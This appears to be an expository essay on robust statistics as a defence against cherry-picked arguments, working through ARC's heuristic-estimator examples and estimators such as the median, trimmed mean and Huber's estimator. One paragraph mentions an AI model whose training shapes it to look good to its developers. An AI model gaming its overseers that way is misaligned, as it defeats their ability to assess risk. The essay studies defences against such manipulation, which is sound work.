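# Robust statistics as a defence against selectively presented arguments

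## What is the problem, and what would a robust estimator do about it?

Robust statistics studies estimation from partly corrupted data. Statisticians have worked on it since the 1960s, as Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) recount in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. Their standard question is how to recover an average, for example, when an unknown minority of the numbers is wrong, possibly because an opponent chose them to do damage. Most of this work concerns measurements, but arguments raise a similar difficulty. When a judge, an investor or a computer program forms an estimate from arguments that somebody else supplies, a clever selection can move the estimate far from the truth even if every argument is sound. One possible defence is to apply robust statistics, treating each argument as a data point and combining the arguments by a rule that limits how far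 any small group of them can move the estimate.

The *proposer* is the party, possibly hostile, who chooses which arguments the reasoner sees. The *verifier* is the reasoner who receives them and forms the estimate. A *consideration* is a single argument or piece of evidence that bears on the quantity being estimated. Proposers *cherry-pick* when they present only those valid considerations that push the estimate in the direction they want.

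### Proofs, and arguments that later arguments can overturn

In mathematics, the proposer's motives do not matter when a proof checker can judge the argument. A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a purported proof and determines whether the argument proves the statement, disproves it, or does neither. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls such a program a proof verifier, but we use "checker" to distinguish it from the verifier who weighs considerations.

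The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, is a recent case. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Anthropic's AI system Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Hardly anyone could read that much code attentively, but nobody has to, because Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and the earlier results. People must still confirm that the formal theorem is the one they had in mind (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). A hostile author could waste the checker's running time but could not get a false theorem past a sound checker. If the author withheld the proof, the checker would return "settles nothing", and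 the reader would stay ignorant but would not come to believe anything false.

Few questions can be settled by proof. Christiano and colleagues mention the temperature of a simulated room after someone opens a window, which people can estimate sensibly but will probably never settle by proof. Their main example, from number theory, concerns twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture claims that there are infinitely many such pairs. In early September 2026 the statistician Su Weijie had just used an AI model to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, but he told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the conjecture itself was still far from solved.

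A rough count of twin primes is nevertheless easy to get. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same holds for the number two places further on. The chance that both are prime is very hard to calculate, but someone who knows of no link between the two events can provisionally multiply the probabilities:

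P(x and x + 2 are both prime) ≈ (1/ln N) × (1/ln N) = 1/(ln N)²

That gives about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs below N. The multiplication relies on the *presumption of independence*, which treats two quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a relation. The expected count grows without limit as N grows, so applying the presumption again, this time across different pairs, gives the conjecture a probability of 1.

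The estimate then needs several corrections. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime. But if 3 does not divide x, it divides x + 2 half the time instead of a third of the time, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Larger primes have similar but smaller effects, and the odd primes together multiply the estimate by about 0.66. Overall, the known corrections raise the estimate by roughly 30 per cent. A verifier could reason correctly and still double the estimate after learning only about the prime 2, or cut it by a third after learning only about the odd primes.

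A correction can also overturn an estimate entirely. The same method, applied to pairs of consecutive numbers x and x + 1, again predicts about N/(ln N)² prime pairs and again gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many. But there is exactly one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish uncertainty due to *chance* (the primes might happen to fall unusually) from uncertainty due to *defeasibility* (a new consideration might change the estimate altogether). The probabilities inside the argument measure only chance. A proposer who withholds a consideration exploits defeasibility, so the verifier cannot detect the problem from its error bars.

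We would lose a lot by refusing all such arguments. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of the conjectures.

They want an algorithm that does for revisable arguments what a proof checker does for proofs, and they call it a *heuristic estimator*. It takes a formally specified quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess, open to revision. It needs a set because a single revisable argument doesn't settle a question the way a proof does, so Alice's reason for a claim and Bob's reason against it must both go into the estimate. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, a later post from the organisation where the three authors worked, adds that a heuristic estimator, like a proof checker,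 only incorporates the arguments it receives and does not look for its own. The proposer's choice of arguments therefore directly affects the estimate.

The algorithm is still hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues knew of none with all the formal properties they wanted, and the later post leaves the question open. The essay *steelmanning heuristic arguments* is more sceptical. It argues that statistical and logical reasoning are entirely separate, and that the twin-prime case is merely adjacent to both and is no evidence that a combined system exists. That may be right. If so, there would be no prospect of a general algorithm, but selective proposers would still be a problem, since people weigh revisable arguments every day without any formal system.

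### Falsehoods, additions and omissions

A small example from the Alignment Research Center quantifies what a proposer can do. The verifier wants to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. A verifier who has computed nothing should guess 4.5 for each digit, the average of 0 to 9, and therefore 90 for the sum of all 20. Each argument is a calculation of one digit. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, and learning this raises the estimate to 90.5.

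Suppose an honest proposer shows the first five digits, 5, 4, 1, 9 and 0. They add up to 19, and the verifier counts each of the fifteen unseen digits as 4.5, which gives an estimate of 86.5. The true sum is 78, so the estimate is fairly close. Now suppose the proposer wants a high estimate.

The proposer can state a falsehood, for instance that the sixth decimal digit of √103 is 9 when it is 1, and the estimate then rises to 94.5.

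The proposer can instead add considerations that are valid but misleading. The digits for 110, 114 and 116 are 8, 8 and 9. If the proposer shows these along with the five honest considerations, the verifier's estimate is 98.

The proposer can also leave considerations out. If it omits the digits for 103 and 105, a 1 and a 0, the verifier sees only 5, 4 and 9, and its estimate is 94.5, the same as with the lie.

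Checking validity stops only the falsehood. A verifier who recalculates √103 will catch the false digit but find nothing wrong with the added digits, and an omission leaves nothing to check. In this toy problem, the verifier knows that there are twenty digits and can see which are missing. Nobody has a complete list of the relevant arguments for the twin primes, let alone for a question about economic policy or a defendant's guilt.

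Whether a proposer has added considerations or left some out depends on a baseline, the set that an honest proposer would have shown. A verifier who sees eight digits of unknown origin cannot tell whether somebody added three high ones to an honest five or removed four low ones from an honest twelve. Any defence must therefore include some assumption about the baseline. Christiano and colleagues construct cases in which neither more arguments nor a rival proposer corrects the distortion caused by selection. They conclude that a verifier who wants reliable estimates from untrusted arguments needs reasonable beliefs about how the proposer selected them.

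### What robust statistics promises

Robust statisticians require only a limit on how much of the data the adversary controls, so the verifier does not need to know how the adversary selects what to present.

Diakonikolas and Kane set the problem up as a game. It starts with n honest data points drawn from an unknown distribution. An adversary inspects all of them and replaces up to εn with arbitrary points. The estimator then receives the altered set without being told which points were replaced. Here ε is the *contamination fraction*, the share of the data that the adversary may add, remove or replace, and it must be below one half. With a hundred points and ε = 0.1, the adversary can look at all hundred and replace any ten with numbers of its choice. Statisticians also study weaker adversaries. In the model of Peter Huber, one of the founders of the field, the adversary can only add points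 and must do so without seeing the honest ones.

A robust estimator comes with a guarantee that holds for every choice the adversary could make. If the honest points follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, there are enough of them, and ε is not too close to one half, the median of the altered set satisfies, with high probability,

|estimate − true mean| ≤ Cε

where C is a constant that does not depend on what the adversary did. The ordinary average has no such bound, because a single absurd value can drag it anywhere. Since the guarantee covers every strategy, the verifier does not have to guess the adversary's aims or method.

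One limit of the guarantee that matters for arguments is that some error always remains, however much data arrives, whereas with uncorrupted data the error eventually disappears. Suppose two bell curves have means that differ by an amount proportional to ε, the fraction of data that is corrupted. An adversary can contaminate each curve so that the two mixtures are identical, and then no estimator can tell which mean was the true one.

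The honest data must also be well behaved. Diakonikolas and Kane give the example of a distribution in which only one value ever repeats. That value equals the mean and appears in a fraction ε of the draws. Without an adversary, finding the mean is trivial because one only has to wait for a value to appear twice. An adversary who deletes every copy of that value removes all information about the mean. This attack by omission succeeds because everything the verifier needed was in a small part of the data.

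Statisticians and writers on AI safety use the phrase "adversarially robust estimator" differently. In statistics it means an estimator that withstands corrupted data points. *Heavy-tailed Estimation is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* proves that any such estimator also copes with the extreme values that occur naturally in some honest data. Winer's 2026 *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center, applies the phrase to an estimate of how often a trained AI model would cause a catastrophe. The plan there is to compute the estimate from the model's internal structure and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimate must stay accurate even if training has shaped the model's parameters to look good to its developers. In that setting the threat comes from the model itself, and there is no contamination fraction. From here on, the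 phrase has its statistical meaning.

### The proposal

The proposal is for the verifier to combine considerations with a robust estimator instead of a sum or an average. If the proposer controls at most a fraction ε of the considerations, and the honest ones are well behaved, the proposer can move the estimate only by a bounded amount, whether by adding, withholding or replacing considerations. This bound would hold even if the proposer included falsehoods, because the adversary in the statistical game may enter any number. A validity check would still be useful, because it limits what the proposer can write.

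Whether a robust estimator would help depends largely on how closely considerations resemble data points. Statisticians usually assume that each data point is a separate measurement of the same unknown, which makes the middle of the data a sensible estimate. In the square-root example, each digit instead reveals a different part of a sum, so a verifier who discarded the extreme digits would lose parts of the answer.

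The contamination fraction is a further difficulty, because the guarantee holds only if most of the considerations are honest. A verifier who hears only from the proposer has no such majority to rely on, so the guarantee offers no protection. The verifier needs a source of honest considerations, perhaps its own search or several proposers, most of whom are honest.

A rule that limits the influence of any small group of considerations will also respond weakly when a small group should settle the matter. For example, the fact that one of any two consecutive integers is even is enough to refute the claim that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime. A verifier who treated this fact as an outlier would go on believing the claim.

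## How far can chosen arguments move an ordinary estimator?

The damage depends on how the verifier combines the considerations it receives. Christiano and colleagues work it out for a simple case, in which the unknown quantity is a sum and each consideration is an exact calculation of one term:

X = Σ a(x) f(x)

Here a(x) is a known weight and f(x) is a number that the verifier could calculate but has not. The verifier has no reason to expect f(x) to be positive rather than negative, so its best guess for every term is zero. It knows of no link between the terms either, so learning one tells it nothing about the rest. Once the proposer has shown the terms x₁ to xₖ, the estimate is

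a(x₁)f(x₁) + … + a(xₖ)f(xₖ)

and every unseen term counts as zero. The square-root example followed the same rule, except that there each unseen digit counted as 4.5.

If the first thousand values of f all came out at 7, a pollster would infer that most of the others are close to 7 as well. Christiano and colleagues call this an inductive update. Its size depends on whether the terms shown are representative, and therefore on who picked them. Their own rule is deductive. If a term turns out 1 higher than expected, the sum is also 1 higher than expected, no matter who picked the term, because the term is part of the sum.

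The deductive rule is also harder to exploit. Suppose a sum has 10,000 terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01, and a proposer shows 100 positive ones. A verifier who extrapolates from them will estimate the sum at 100, while one who follows the deductive rule will estimate it at 1. All the failures below occur under this more cautious rule.

### A valid proof that makes the estimate worse

Reading a correct proof never moves someone further from the truth. A heuristic estimator would have a similar property if adding a valid consideration never increased the distance between its estimate and the true value. Christiano and colleagues call this property *monotonic improvement*, but they do not include it in their requirements because they do not expect even an ideal estimator to have it.

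Their example has three unknowns, A, B and C, each equal to +1 or −1. The estimate of A + B + C starts at 0, and a proof that A = 1 raises it to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof increases the error from 1 to 2.

A proof can make the estimate worse through bad luck alone. If the signs are like fair coin tosses, a randomly chosen proof does so a quarter of the time. The verifier should still look at it, because doing so lowers the expected error from 1.5 to 1.

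A proposer who already knows all three values can do harm much more often. If the three signs are not all the same, two of them match and the sum has their sign, so the proposer can move the estimate in the wrong direction by revealing only the third value. The signs differ in six of the eight possible cases, so the proposer succeeds three quarters of the time.

### Ten thousand small terms

With more terms, the error can become much larger than the verifier's uncertainty. In the sum of 10,000 terms of ±0.01, each term has a variance of 0.0001, so the sum has a standard deviation of 1. Before seeing any terms, the verifier can be about 95 per cent sure that the sum lies between −2 and 2. A proposer who shows only the positive terms, of which there are about 5,000, can move the estimate to about +50 even though every calculation is correct.

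The proposer gains this much by choosing terms that don't cancel. In a random selection of k terms, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 0.01 × √k. If all k terms have the same sign, the total is 0.01 × k. A hundred random terms therefore move the estimate by about 0.1, while a hundred chosen ones move it by 1. With 5,000 terms, the figures are about 0.7 and 50.

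Christiano and colleagues note that if a sum has n terms and a standard deviation of σ, cherry-picking can produce an error of order σ√n. Here σ√n is 100, which is what the sum would be if every term were positive. Only about half of them are, so the proposer gets to about 50.

Meanwhile, the verifier's stated uncertainty shrinks, because it has half the terms and estimates that the other 5,000 sum to 0 ± 0.7. It would therefore report 50 ± 0.7 when the truth is near 0, about 70 standard deviations away. A person who saw 5,000 positive terms and no negative ones would suspect the proposer, but the verifier's rule does not account for this imbalance.

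An honest party can't easily repair the estimate either. All the remaining terms are negative, but each one lowers the estimate by only 0.01, so bringing it back to within 1 of the truth takes about 4,900 of them. By then the verifier has seen 9,900 of the 10,000 terms and could have added up the whole sum itself with little extra work.

The same rule appears in the Alignment Research Center's current work, which involves no proposer. One example is estimating the average of the Liouville function over the numbers up to 2³⁰, roughly a billion. The function is +1 for a number with an even number of prime factors and −1 for a number with an odd number. The estimator calculates some of the values, counts the rest as zero and divides the total by 2³⁰. It picks the values itself, either at random or by starting from 1, so nobody can steer it by selection. It still assumes, without proof, that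 the values at different numbers are uncorrelated.

If a hostile proposer picked the values instead, about 33,000 of them would shift the estimate by one standard deviation. All the positive values together would raise it to about one half, although the true average is close to zero.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) still count cherry-picking among the main unsolved problems in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. They ask what an estimator should return when an argument computes all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones. Perhaps it should return the total of the positive terms, in which case they would want a separate measure of argument quality, on which this argument would score badly. Or perhaps the estimator should have to detect the selection itself.

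Their candidate measure of quality is *surprise accounting*, which penalises an argument for every calculation it presents. A list of 5,000 separately computed terms would be penalised far more than a short argument that accounts for the sum as a whole. They expect this to help people search for good arguments, but not to stop bad ones from skewing the estimate.

### A sum that never settles

In a finite sum the verifier can at least get the right answer by calculating everything. Christiano and colleagues' next example removes that option. Each f(x) is again +1 or −1 with equal probability, but the list is infinite and the weights shrink:

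X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …, with s between 1/2 and 1

The variance of X is the sum of 1/x²ˢ over all x. This sum is finite because 2s is greater than 1, so X is almost certainly finite. When s is 2/3, the variance is about 3.6 and the standard deviation about 1.9.

The positive terms alone add up to about half the sum of 1/xˢ, which is infinite because s is less than 1. The negative terms likewise add up to minus infinity. X is finite only because the positive and negative terms cancel as the series goes along, and a proposer can withhold the terms of one sign. With s = 2/3, the positive terms among the first thousand bring the estimate to about 14, and those among the first million bring it to about 149. Bernhard Riemann proved a related result in the 19th century, that reordering the terms of such a series can make it add up to any number.

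A verifier who has already received many honest considerations can still be misled by dishonest ones. Suppose that s = 2/3 and an honest party has calculated the first million terms. The sum of the missing terms has a standard deviation of only about 0.17, so the estimate is very good. The proposer then goes through the next 214,000 terms and shows only the positive ones, about 107,000 of them, which is about a ninth as many as the honest party supplied. Each is worth only about 0.0001, but together they raise the estimate by 10, nearly 60 times that standard deviation.

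No amount of honest work changes this, because the remaining positive weight is always infinite. The proposer could also drive the estimate down as far as it liked, and then back up.

### Why a debate does not fix it

One remedy is to let a rival proposer answer. One side tries to raise the estimate and the other tries to lower it, and they take turns showing one term each. This would work in the series above because positive and negative terms are equally common and equally large. Both sides would advance through the list at about the same pace, and their omissions would roughly cancel.

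Christiano and colleagues make the remedy fail by giving the two kinds of term different sizes. Let f(x) be 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. The average value is still zero, since 2 × 1/3 = 1 × 2/3, and the series still almost certainly has a finite sum. But an argument for a high value now reveals a 2, while an equally long argument for a low value reveals only a −1.

Both debaters do best to play their largest remaining term, which is the earliest one in the list. Since a third of the values are 2, the high side's i-th term is at about position 3i. Two thirds are −1, so the low side's i-th term is at about position 3i/2. After m exchanges, in which each side has shown m terms, the estimate is approximately

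Σ [ 2/(3i)ˢ − 1/(3i/2)ˢ ], for i from 1 to m

Both parts of the bracket contain 1/iˢ, so it can be taken outside:

estimate ≈ (2 − 2ˢ)/3ˢ × (1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + … + 1/mˢ)

The first factor is positive whenever s is less than 1, and the second grows without limit, so the estimate goes to plus infinity even though X is finite.

With s = 2/3, the first factor is about 0.198. After 1,000 exchanges the second factor is about 27.6, so the estimate is about 5.5. The true sum has a standard deviation of about 2.7, so the estimate is about two standard deviations from zero and the debate has done only moderate harm so far. After a million exchanges the estimate is about 59, or 22 standard deviations.

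The drift happens because the low side falls behind. After 1,000 exchanges, the high side has shown every 2 up to about position 3,000, but the low side has shown the −1s only up to about position 1,500. The verifier has therefore seen both kinds of term in the first half of that range but only 2s in the second half. There are about 500 of these extra 2s at this point, and the number grows as the debate goes on.

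Giving the low side two turns for each of its opponent's would let it keep up, but whoever set that rule would need to know in advance that low terms are half the size and twice as common. If the verifier does not know this, equal speaking time favours the side whose terms are larger, even if both sides are honest about every term they show.

### Why known limits do not fix it

The sums so far have had no provable upper or lower limit, or only very loose ones. A verifier who could prove that the answer lay in a narrow range might seem better protected. Christiano and colleagues test this by cutting off the infinite sum at −1 and 1. Let clip(y) equal y when y is between −1 and 1, and otherwise equal whichever of −1 and 1 is nearer. Let S(N) be the sum of the first N terms f(x)/x^(2/3), where f(x) is again +1 or −1 with equal probability. The quantity to estimate is

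X = lim sup clip(S(N)) as N → ∞

The "lim sup" is the highest value the clipped sums keep returning to, however far along the list one goes. If S(N) converges, as it almost certainly does, the lim sup is the clipped value of the infinite sum. Using it ensures that X exists and provably lies between −1 and 1 for any f.

Suppose the proposer shows negative terms until they total less than −100. The unseen terms have a standard deviation of about 1.9, and the verifier has no reason to expect their total to be positive rather than negative. The full sum can exceed −1 only if the unseen terms add up to more than 99, and the verifier gives this a probability below 0.1 per cent. Its estimate of X is therefore almost exactly −1. If the proposer then shows enough positive terms to take the total above +100, the estimate moves to almost exactly +1.

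The proposer can repeat this forever, whatever the true value of X, but each swing takes more chosen terms than the last. Moving the estimate from 0 to one extreme takes about 150,000 terms, reaching the other takes another 1.2 million, and returning takes about 3.9 million. Limits on the proposer's time would therefore give the verifier some protection, but the proven range guarantees only that the estimate stays within it. Christiano and colleagues add that a lopsided version of this example, like the one with 2 and −1, would also make a debate oscillate forever.

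A proven range helps only if it is narrow compared with the precision the verifier needs. A proof that the 10,000-term sum lies between −3 and 3 would rule out the estimate of +50, but the proposer could still move the estimate anywhere within that range.

### What the failures imply

These cases are why Christiano and colleagues want the verifier to have beliefs about how the proposer chose the arguments. For instance, if the verifier knows that the proposer picked the argument that would raise the estimate most, the absence of a stronger argument is evidence that should lower the estimate. An estimator that assumes nothing about selection cannot draw this inference. Christiano and colleagues still regard its output as a reasonable belief when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments, and they think studying such an estimator can clarify how the content of an argument should change a belief.

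The examples also limit what one can demand of an estimator. Christiano and colleagues hope for *soundness*: whatever arguments someone has given against a true statement, further arguments can bring its probability back above zero. A stronger property would be that, after some set of arguments for a true statement, no later arguments can push its probability back towards zero. The infinite series rules this out. Even if the sum is positive and an honest party has shown a great many terms, a proposer can always show enough further negative terms to make "the sum is positive" look as improbable as it likes.

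Recovery may also take a long reply. Christiano and colleagues try to set a limit on how long a good argument for a true statement should be, and they let that limit grow with the length of the opposing argument. They added this allowance because of cherry-picking but doubt that it fully deals with the problem. In the 10,000-term sum, the reply to 5,000 positive terms had to be nearly as long as the attack.

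They conclude, more hopefully, that the trouble seems confined to "poorly behaved" quantities. This matters because their main goal is an estimator that handles well-supported conjectures correctly even under attack. For twin primes, for example, they want some formal version of the standard argument to keep the estimate close to the standard answer, whatever misleading arguments accompany it.

What counts as close varies with the problem. Christiano and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a function widely used in cryptography that turns data into a string of 256 bits. They estimate a probability of about 63 per cent that some 256-bit input produces an output of all zeros. Anyone can change that estimate by about 2⁻²⁵⁶ by testing a single input, but an argument that changed it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major advance in code-breaking. They write that if a subtler kind of cherry-picking could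 cause large revisions in ordinary cases like these, their goal would be impossible and the whole project of formalising such arguments would be in doubt.

Christiano and colleagues do not define "poorly behaved", and they have no theorem that estimates of all other quantities eventually settle. They think the missing condition may resemble absolute convergence, which for a series means that the terms have a finite total even when all of them are counted as positive. With weights of 1/x² instead of 1/x^(2/3), for example, the absolute values of all the terms after the first hundred add up to less than 0.01, so a proposer who starts there can hardly move the estimate. But they do not know how to state such a condition for quantities in general. The considerations about twin primes, for instance, are not terms of a sum with known weights, so there is no obvious total to check. They had also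 hoped that a provable bound would guarantee the condition, but the clipped sum shows that it does not.

Even a precise version of that condition might not protect a verifier much. The sum with 10,000 terms converges absolutely, as every finite sum does, yet a proposer could still push its estimate 50 standard deviations from the truth. A useful condition would have to limit how far the estimate can move before the verifier has seen nearly all the terms. It might compare the total size of the terms with the standard deviation of their sum. The total size is 100 and the standard deviation is 1 for the 10,000 terms, compared with about 1.6 and 1.0 for random signs with weights of 1/x². It is an open question whether any such comparison extends beyond sums.

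## How do robust estimators of a single number limit an adversary?

Cherry-picking works on a sum because each new term changes the total by its full value, whatever the other terms are. An average has the same weakness. Robust estimators limit how much any one number can affect the result. They are easiest to understand when many people have measured the same unknown quantity, most of them honestly.

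Suppose the honest measurements follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the right answer is 0. An adversary plants numbers, all equal to +50, until they make up 10 per cent of the final sample, for example 100 out of 1,000.

Samples this bad occur even without an adversary. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, thought it normal for 5 to 10 per cent of values to be wrong, because people misplace decimal points and copy figures incorrectly. He traces the field to John Tukey, who showed in 1960 how badly the mean performs under slight contamination, and to Peter Huber, who developed the first real theory in 1964. Hampel added the breakdown point and the influence function in 1968.

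### The mean and the median

The mean is the total divided by the count:

mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

In the example, the honest numbers average about 0 and the planted ones contribute 0.1 × 50, so the mean is about 5. An adversary who wants a mean of 500 can plant 5,000 instead of 50.

The median is the middle number. If x(1) ≤ x(2) ≤ … ≤ x(n) are the numbers in sorted order and n is odd,

median = x((n + 1)/2)

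and if n is even, the median is the average of the two middle numbers. To find it in the example, we need the value x that has half the sample below it. The planted numbers all lie above x, so the lower half consists entirely of honest numbers, which make up 90 per cent of the sample. Writing Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution below x, we get

0.9 · Φ(x) = 0.5

so Φ(x) is about 0.556 and x is about 0.14. The value 50 does not appear in this equation. Planting the numbers at +5,000, or at +1, would also give 0.14.

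More data does not remove the error that planted numbers cause. If a tenth of the sample is always planted, the median settles on 0.14 instead of 0 as the sample grows. Chance typically moves it about 0.13 away from that value with 100 numbers, but only about 0.001 with a million.

The median's remaining error grows with the share of the sample that the adversary plants, from about 0.013 at 1 per cent to 0.32 at 20 per cent, 0.97 at 40 per cent and 2.06 at 49 per cent. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, proves that the median has the smallest possible worst-case error of this kind among rules where adding the same amount to every number adds that amount to the estimate.

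Throwing out the strange numbers and averaging the rest can fail, because the planted numbers also affect the test for strangeness. One common rule discards anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. Here the planted numbers have raised the mean to 5 and the standard deviation to about 15.03, so +50 is only 2.99 standard deviations away and the rule discards nothing. Planting the numbers further out would not expose them, because the standard deviation would grow in proportion. Loh calls this outliers "masking" each other. With a better measure of spread, the rule would discard the +50s but still keep numbers planted at +2, which look like honest ones.

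### Breakdown point and influence function

An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data an adversary must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing one number can move the mean arbitrarily far, however large the sample, so the mean's breakdown point is effectively 0. The median has a breakdown point of one half. If an adversary replaces four numbers out of ten, the median still lies within the range of the six unaltered numbers, but replacing five can move it arbitrarily far.

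If an estimator shifts by the same amount as the data, its breakdown point cannot exceed one half. An adversary who controls half the sample can plant a copy of the honest half shifted up by a million, and nothing in the sample shows which half is honest. Other estimators can have a higher breakdown point, but only by ignoring evidence. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that a constant estimator has a breakdown point of 1. An adversary cannot mislead a verifier who gives the same answer to every question, but that verifier also learns nothing from the evidence.

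The influence function measures the effect of a very small amount of contamination at a chosen point x. Let T(F) be the estimate when the data follow the distribution F, and let Δₓ be the distribution that always gives x. Then

IF(x) = limit, as t → 0, of [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t

For the mean, the influence function IF(x) is x minus the mean, which grows without limit as x moves away from the mean. For the median m, it is +1/(2f(m)) when x is above m and −1/(2f(m)) when x is below, where f(m) is the density of the data at m. For standard normal data, the median's values are about ±1.25, so a number planted at +50 has about 40 times as much influence on the mean as on the median.

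Multiplying the influence by the contamination fraction gives a quick forecast of the damage. For the median, this gives 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125, close to the actual 0.14. According to a rule of thumb that Loh reproduces from a textbook Hampel co-wrote, such forecasts are quite accurate when the contamination fraction is up to a quarter of the breakdown point, and still usable up to half of it.

### Rules between the mean and the median

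Even when all the data are honest, the median differs from the average if the data are skewed. Hampel gives incomes as a case where robust methods do not apply, because a few very large incomes are genuine and belong in the average. For normally distributed data, the median is also a less precise estimate than the mean. Several other rules are designed to keep more of the information in the sample.

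The *trimmed mean* drops the k smallest and k largest numbers and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = [x(k + 1) + … + x(n − k)] / (n − 2k)

With k = 0 the trimmed mean is the ordinary mean, and with the largest possible k it is the median. In the example, trimming 10 per cent from each end removes all 100 planted numbers along with the 100 lowest honest ones. The remaining 800 are honest, but they average about 0.21 because the lowest honest numbers are gone. If the verifier trims only 5 per cent from each end, 50 planted numbers remain and the estimate is about 2.9.

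The breakdown point of a trimmed mean is the share trimmed from each end. Its influence function rises with an observation's value, x, up to the cut-off and is flat beyond it, at about 1.60 for 10 per cent trimming. Trimming an extreme number does not remove all its influence, because an honest number that would otherwise have been trimmed stays in.

*Huber's estimator* keeps every number but limits its pull. It is the value θ that solves

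ψ(x₁ − θ) + ψ(x₂ − θ) + … + ψ(xₙ − θ) = 0

where ψ(u) equals u when u is between −c and c, equals c when u is larger, and equals −c when u is smaller. Without the limit c, the solution would be the mean, since deviations from the mean add up to zero. With c = 1.5, a value that Hampel gives as an example, each planted number pulls as if it were only 1.5 above the estimate. The honest numbers balance that pull when θ is about 0.19. A very small c gives nearly the median and a very large one nearly the mean.

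Huber's estimator has a breakdown point of one half if the verifier knows the spread of the honest data, because c must be set in proportion to that spread. Its influence function has the same shape as ψ, and with c = 1.5 it never exceeds 1.73 on standard normal data.

The *median of means* divides the sample at random into k blocks of equal size, averages each block and takes the median of the averages:

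median of means = median(mean of block 1, …, mean of block k)

Averages of blocks of numbers are less lopsided than the numbers themselves, so the median of those averages is closer to the true mean. But one planted number spoils the average of its whole block. If every planted number lands in a different block, the verifier needs more than twice as many blocks as planted numbers to keep most blocks clean. The breakdown point is therefore about 1 divided by twice the block size.

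With 10 per cent contamination, blocks of four are safe. About 66 per cent of them contain no planted number, and the means of these clean blocks have a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimate solves 0.656 · Φ(x/0.5) = 0.5, which gives x ≈ 0.36. With blocks of seven, only about 48 per cent are clean, and in a large sample the estimate jumps to about 6.6, which is worse than the plain mean.

| Rule | Breakdown point | Largest influence on standard normal data | Estimate in the example |
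|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | unlimited | 5 |
| Median | 1/2 | 1.25 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 1/10 | 1.60 | 0.21 |
| Huber's estimator, c = 1.5 | 1/2 | 1.73 | 0.19 |
| Median of means, blocks of four | 1/8 | 2.51 | 0.36 |

On real data too, the median, the trimmed mean and Huber's estimator can lie closer to each other than to the mean. Hampel reanalysed a well-known set of ten differences in extra sleep between two drugs. Nine of the differences were between 0 and 2.4 hours, and one was 4.6 hours. The mean is 1.58 hours, while the median is 1.30, the 10 per cent trimmed mean is 1.40 and a version of Huber's estimator is 1.38.

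### Adding, deleting and replacing

So far the adversary has only added numbers. Deleting or replacing honest ones moves the median by different amounts.

Suppose the verifier would have received 1,000 honest numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the adversary may tamper with 100. Deleting the 100 lowest raises the median from about 0 to about 0.13. Replacing 100 numbers from below the median with +50 raises it further, because this removes numbers below the median and adds numbers above it. The new median x satisfies Φ(x) − 0.1 = 0.5, so x is about 0.25.

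Whatever numbers the adversary writes, it cannot move the median outside the range from about −0.25 to 0.25. Replacing 100 numbers shifts each position in the sorted list by at most 100 places, so the altered median must lie between roughly the 400th and the 600th of the original numbers.

Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico use the same fact about positions in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025). If the verifier trims at least as many numbers from each end as the adversary replaced, the result lies between two averages of the honest sample, each of which leaves out more numbers at one end than at the other. With 10 per cent replaced and 10 per cent trimmed from each end, one average leaves out the highest 20 per cent of the honest numbers and the other the lowest 20 per cent. For standard normal data, these averages are about −0.35 and 0.35. If the verifier trims fewer numbers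 from each end than the adversary replaced, the adversary can move the result without limit.

### Guarantees without a bell curve

These figures depend on the honest numbers being normal. Oliveira and colleagues assume much less. The honest numbers must be independent draws from one distribution, and the adversary may replace up to εn of them after looking. The verifier chooses an acceptable probability of failure, δ, and trims about εn + ln(4/δ) numbers from each end. If the honest distribution has a finite standard deviation σ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

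|trimmed mean − true mean| ≤ C σ (√ε + √(ln(4/δ)/n))

where C is a constant that does not depend on the distribution, as long as the trimming leaves a fixed share of the sample. For 1,000 numbers with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the verifier would trim 106 from each end. The term with n in it shrinks as data accumulates, while √ε stays.

The error bound is smaller when extreme honest values are rarer. If the fourth power of the deviations has a finite average, the √ε in the bound becomes ε^(3/4), and for normal data it is close to ε. Some guarantee holds even when the variance is infinite. Under the same assumptions, no estimator can do better by more than a constant factor.

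The verifier has to supply ε, which it will rarely know. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) show in *Robust Multivariate Mean Estimation* that an upper limit on ε is enough for a close relative of the trimmed mean, although the guaranteed error then depends on that limit instead of the true ε. Setting the limit high to be safe therefore weakens the guarantee, and setting it below the true ε may leave the verifier with no guarantee.

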